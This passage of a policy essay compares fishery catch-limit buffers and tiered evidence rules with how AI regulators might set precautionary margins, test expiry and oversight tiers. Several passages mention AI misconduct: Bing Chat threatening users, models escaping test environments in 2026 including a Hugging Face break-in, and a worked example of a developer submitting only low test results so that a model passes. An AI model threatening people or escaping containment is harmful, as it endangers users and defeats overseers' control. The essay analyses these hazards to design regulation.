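The last step in precision looks by far the most expensive. But the figures are for different fish, so they don't show what it would cost to improve the estimate for any one of them. In 2010 the fishery's catch was worth A$89 million across more than 30 stocks, so a A$300,000 assessment would cost about a tenth of the average stock's annual value.

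Managers can also spend nothing on data and aim for a larger stock, which protects it much as a buffer does. Dichmont and colleagues built a simple model of this choice that adds up the costs of restricting a fishery, failing to notice a depleted stock, forgoing catch and assessing the stock. If precision were free, the cheapest policy would be a perfect estimate. As precision gets more expensive, it becomes cheaper to accept a rougher estimate and leave more fish in the sea.

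The answer also depends on what managers value. When the model put most weight on revenue, the cheapest response to a more variable stock was to fish it harder. When it put little weight on revenue and the stock varied greatly, the cheapest response was to close the fishery. The team didn't fit the model to a real fishery and assumed unbiased assessments, so the results are general principles rather than a price at which to stop buying data.

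As a rough example using the west coast's current buffers, suppose a stock has an estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes and the council has chosen a P* of 0.40. If a better assessment moves the stock from category 2 to category 1 without changing the estimate, the permitted catch rises from 776 to 881 tonnes. If the assessment costs an extra A$230,000 and boats make A$1,000 on each tonne, the additional 105 tonnes cover that cost in a little over two years. If boats make only A$100 a tonne, the additional catch brings in A$10,500 a year, and the fleet is better off keeping the larger buffer.

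This calculation leaves out the effect of better data on the stock. In the ecosystem simulations, managing a species for 45 years cost a median of $4.9 million under tier 1 and $0.46 million under tier 7. Including the extra assessments that warning signs triggered raised the tier 7 figure to $2.65 million. Median profits under the two tiers differed by more than $760 million. Dichmont and colleagues conclude that monitoring and assessment are among the smallest costs of a fishery, and that the largest is often the catch lost through bad management.

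### When is an AI test worth requiring?

EU regulators have a legal test for whether a measure is proportionate. As Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, the measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves the law's aim consistently and achieves some minimum level of effectiveness. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work as well, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

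Suppose the AI Office wanted a developer to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. That trial was too small to be conclusive, so repeating it at the same size might not be suitable. A trial ten times as large could give a clearer answer, but it might not be necessary if the developer offered to apply the stronger safeguards straight away, which could protect the public just as well for less money.

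Regulators have some discretion in these decisions but, as Mougán and colleagues point out, no established method for judging when an evaluation is proportionate. They could therefore require too little testing or too much.

Excessive requirements burden small developers most, because a test costs about the same for a company of any size. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the Illinois audit requirement, and 6% to 12% for one with revenue of $5 million. Illinois exempts the smaller company but provides no substitute for the evidence an audit would have produced.

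With evidence tiers, the smaller company could skip the audit and accept a larger buffer, much as Australia lets a low-value fishery stay in a lower tier. That only helps if the company can put the necessary safeguards in place. A company that publishes its model's weights can add few safeguards afterwards, so requiring a larger buffer might effectively ban it from publishing them.

### How a stock assessment expires

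Catch limits often rest on an assessment that is several years old. The real population is likely to depart from the assessment's assumptions, so the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes, as the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) explains. The council's scientists therefore recommended a sigma that grows by 7.5% of its starting value each year:

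sigma = baseline sigma × (1 + 0.075 × (years since assessment − 1))

The table gives the resulting cuts at a P* of 0.45.

| Years since assessment | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 11.8% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 15.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

Before this rule, scientists sometimes dealt with an old category 1 assessment by moving it to category 2, which doubled its sigma. The new rule avoids that sudden jump. A fleet can also see in advance how large a cut a delay will bring, and anyone can calculate the cut for a given year with Wetzel's public software, *get_buffer* (2024).

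The 7.5% comes from *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019). The analysis projected each stock forward twice, once from the best estimate of its size and once from a low estimate. In both projections, boats took the catch that the best estimate allowed. The gap between the two projected stock sizes widened each year, and the rate of widening gave the growth in sigma.

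Flatfish assessments went out of date much faster than rockfish ones. Over the projection period, sigma rose 28% for rockfish (from 0.36 to 0.46) and 167% for flatfish (from 0.36 to 0.96). The council's single rate raises sigma by about two-thirds after ten years, so an old flatfish assessment probably gets too small a buffer.

Category 3 evidence doesn't expire. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientists reasoned that the sigma doesn't need to grow because category 3 limits are constant. But a constant limit can still become wrong if the stock changes, and scientists know least about these stocks.

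The clock goes back to year 1 after a full assessment or an update. It doesn't restart if scientists only add the latest catches.

Three months after the scientists made this recommendation, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Agenda Item D.5.a NMFS Report 1* (2019) set out ways to soften its effect. One was to assess some stocks more often. Others included phasing in the cuts over up to three years and raising the maximum P*, neither of which would add evidence.

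### Whales and the 20% rule

The International Whaling Commission's procedure penalizes old data much more heavily. Scientists spent eight years developing it and tested it extensively in simulations (Hammond and Donovan, 2024). The commission endorsed it in 1994 for use if the moratorium on commercial whaling ever ended. The commission had not implemented it by September 2018 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018*, 2018), but Iceland's scientists use the procedure's rules in their advice.

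When new counts aren't available, the phase-out rule takes 20% off the calculated catch. Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute first advised a limit of 168 minke whales for 2026, then lowered it to 134 because it had forgotten to apply the cut (*Correction to newly published minke whale advice*). Under the west coast rules, a category 1 stock at a P* of 0.45 would have to go far more than ten years without a new assessment before the cut reached 20%.

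The same cut applied to fin whales, even though a survey had gone ahead in 2024. According to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus*, the relevant committees hadn't finished reviewing the results, and fog and ice had kept the survey from covering the main feeding grounds properly. The rule depends on what scientists know, so it applies even when the gap in knowledge comes from something whalers can't control, such as fog.

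The North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO) allows its fin whale advice to continue without new estimates, but with a 20% phase-out each year (*MC decisions on SC32 recommendations to parties*, 2026). After five years, the limit would be zero if each cut is 20% of the original limit, or about a third of the original if each cut is 20% of the previous year's limit. Earlier advice, which set a limit of 224 minke whales, was instead valid for at most three years because the last count was already old (NAMMCO, *Report of SC intersessional meeting*, 2017).

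New data don't always add much. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Whaling advice in 2026* predicts that the 2024 estimates will make little difference to the advice because they are highly uncertain. A regulator should therefore check how much a new survey adds before treating the evidence as current.

### How long does an AI test stay valid?

Evidence about an AI model can go out of date when the developer changes the model or when people find better ways to use the same version. For example, better supporting software helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit security flaws.

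A fish stock may turn out to be larger or smaller than an old assessment suggests. With an unchanged AI model, the error mostly runs in one direction, because new tools add to what people can do with it and the old tools remain available. Increasing sigma alone would treat this as scatter. A better rule would also raise the estimate:

capability to assume = estimated capability × growth since the test × exp(z × sigma)

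Suppose a model's time horizon is estimated at 8 hours, with a sigma of 0.50. With P* set at 5%, a regulator would assume a horizon of 18.2 hours on the day of the test. If better tools lengthen the horizon by 5% a month, that figure rises to 24.4 hours after six months. The west coast rule, with no allowance for growth, would raise it only to 18.8 hours.

The 5% is invented, but regulators could measure the real rate by regularly retesting a few older models with current tools. The right expiry date depends heavily on that rate. At 5% a month, growth would use up the buffer in about 17 months. METR's time horizons have been doubling every four months from one model to the next, and if better tools improved a single model that quickly, the buffer would last less than five months. Until the rate is known, a regulator would be safer with an expiry date of a few months than with one of a year.

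Retraining a model or giving it new tools can make a test result out of date before its time limit expires. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied new tests to both effective compute and elapsed time, and a regulator could combine triggers in the same way. To limit the work, it could accept a smaller retest that tries the newest tools on the hardest tasks. A statement that the model hasn't changed shouldn't reset the time limit, just as adding the latest catches to a fish stock assessment doesn't reset the limit there.

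### Rewarding data without rewarding good news

A buffer that shrinks as evidence improves gives people a reason to collect more evidence. *Development of a tier Harvest Strategy approach* (Plagányi, Deng and colleagues, 2016) made this incentive explicit in a preliminary proposal for tropical rock lobster in the Torres Strait, north of Australia. Stakeholders wanted the freedom to run more or fewer surveys, so the researchers proposed tiers that would change the catch limit based on the number of surveys.

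| Tier | Evidence | Adjustment | Limit if the tier's formula gives 700 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catches, catch rates and two surveys a year | 5% bonus | 735 tonnes |
| 2 (in use at the time) | Catches, catch rates and one survey | None | 700 tonnes |
| 3 | Catches and catch rates | 20% penalty | 560 tonnes |
| 4 | No monitoring | Fixed limit | 360 tonnes |

In this example, a fleet that dropped its remaining survey would save the cost of the survey, but its catch limit would fall by 140 tonnes. The lowest limit came from simulations. In these, a constant catch of 360 tonnes carried about the same risk as the tier 2 rule, which allowed roughly twice as much on average. For tier 3, the researchers also tested the effect of boats becoming 10% better at catching lobsters, which would make catch rates overstate the stock. The penalty could therefore cover some bias as well as random error.

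The fleet would earn the bonus for having the second survey, whatever it found. If the survey found few lobsters, the formula would lower the recommended catch, and the 5% bonus would apply to that lower figure. The surveys are independent of the fleet, so it can't withhold bad results.

AI developers have more control over what others see. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. The paper also warns that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, so a large body of evidence may still omit the most important harms.

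Selective reporting could distort a buffer by lowering both the average estimate and the measured uncertainty. Suppose five teams estimate a model's time horizon at 5, 8, 10, 13 and 20 hours. Their average on a logarithmic scale is about 10 hours, with a sigma of 0.52. With a P* of 5%, the regulator assumes a time horizon of about 24 hours, well over a threshold of 16. If the developer submits only the three lowest results, the average falls to 7.4 hours, and sigma falls to 0.35 because those results are closer together. The regulator then assumes about 13 hours, and the model passes.

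The minimum sigma of 0.50 suggested earlier for this kind of evidence would raise the figure to 16.8 hours, just over the threshold, but it wouldn't catch slightly more selective reporting. It would be more reliable to have developers register every test before they run it and to count any missing result against them. Banking supervisors already treat a day with missing figures as an exception.

### Loosening slowly and tightening at once

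Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three tiers of oversight for companies, such as banks, that use AI agents to write software. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's plan and later the release of the code. In the middle tier, a person approves only the release. In the lightest, the code goes out automatically and the company monitors it.

A type of work can move to a lighter tier only if it has had at least 20 consecutive releases without anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the agent's submissions, and the compliance team agrees. Any anomaly, security incident or expansion of the work's scope immediately moves it to a stricter tier.

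This asymmetry makes sense when wrongly relaxing a rule does more damage than conducting an unnecessary review. The ICES cap on yearly changes applied equally to increases and cuts, so it also delayed cuts that a declining stock needed.

Twenty clean releases are weak evidence about rare faults. If one release in 20 has a serious fault, there is a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row, and if one in 100 does, the chance is 82%. A release also counts as clean when the monitoring misses a fault. Because one reported anomaly brings back full review, staff who want to work quickly have a reason not to report anomalies.

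Kang intends uncertain cases to go to a stricter tier, but the published procedure checks whether the code directly affects customers before it checks how confident the classification is. Customer-facing code with a doubtful classification therefore goes to the middle tier, even if it belongs in the strictest. Kang has no data from companies using the scheme. The estimate that it would preserve 84% to 97% of the agents' speed comes from assumptions about how much work would fall into each tier.

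### Tests that cause harm

Collecting more evidence isn't always safe, as the break-in at Hugging Face and the other escapes from test environments in 2026 showed. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training and some of its internal work on Astra.

A regulator that gives developers credit for more tests could encourage more such accidents. To avoid this, the regulator could credit only tests in which the developer had contained the model properly, and treat an escape as evidence about both the model and the containment. The buffer would then apply before testing as well as before release. The earlier buffer is useful because testers know least about a new model when they first give it tools.

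Pauses in testing also complicate expiry. If the clock stops during a pause, old results look more recent than they are. If it keeps running, a developer that halts a dangerous test may face a larger buffer, which gives it a reason to carry on. Under the whale rule, the clock keeps running. An AI regulator could do the same but give the developer a short, fixed period to resume testing safely before the developer has to restrict an existing service. During that period, the developer shouldn't be able to expand access to the model.

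### Who has to prove what

Under all these rules, regulators act on incomplete evidence, and people disagree about whether they should. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence first can delay regulation and make the evidence harder to get, since companies may disclose little until a law requires it. They compare some of today's calls for more research with the arguments that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used to put off regulation.

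Their solution relies on a distinction between rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on a type of model, and rules about how they do it, such as a duty to document and report test results. They think a lack of evidence is a good reason to adopt the second kind, and list 15 goals for such rules.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because the danger turned out to be real in each of the main examples. Those cases show that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but they don't show how often the demand is justified.

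In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They oppose acting on such speculative estimates. Another group of 17 researchers, also quoted by Casper and colleagues, would require strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

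Graded precaution gives Casper and colleagues much of what they want. A regulator can impose a buffer immediately, and a developer that wants a smaller one has to produce evidence. But the developer can keep operating in the meantime, which may be too lenient for anyone who thinks a single failure could be catastrophic.

It also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Setting a buffer requires estimating how far a measurement is likely to be wrong, not how likely a catastrophe is. Regulators could learn the likely error by repeating tests and checking old conclusions. The restriction also commits them to less than a ban would, because it shrinks as the evidence improves.

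The objection still applies to the threshold itself. Repeated tests could show that a model's time horizon is probably between 10 and 20 hours, but not that models become dangerous at 16 hours. The regulator would have to justify the 16-hour threshold, and the developer would have to show whether the model is above or below it.
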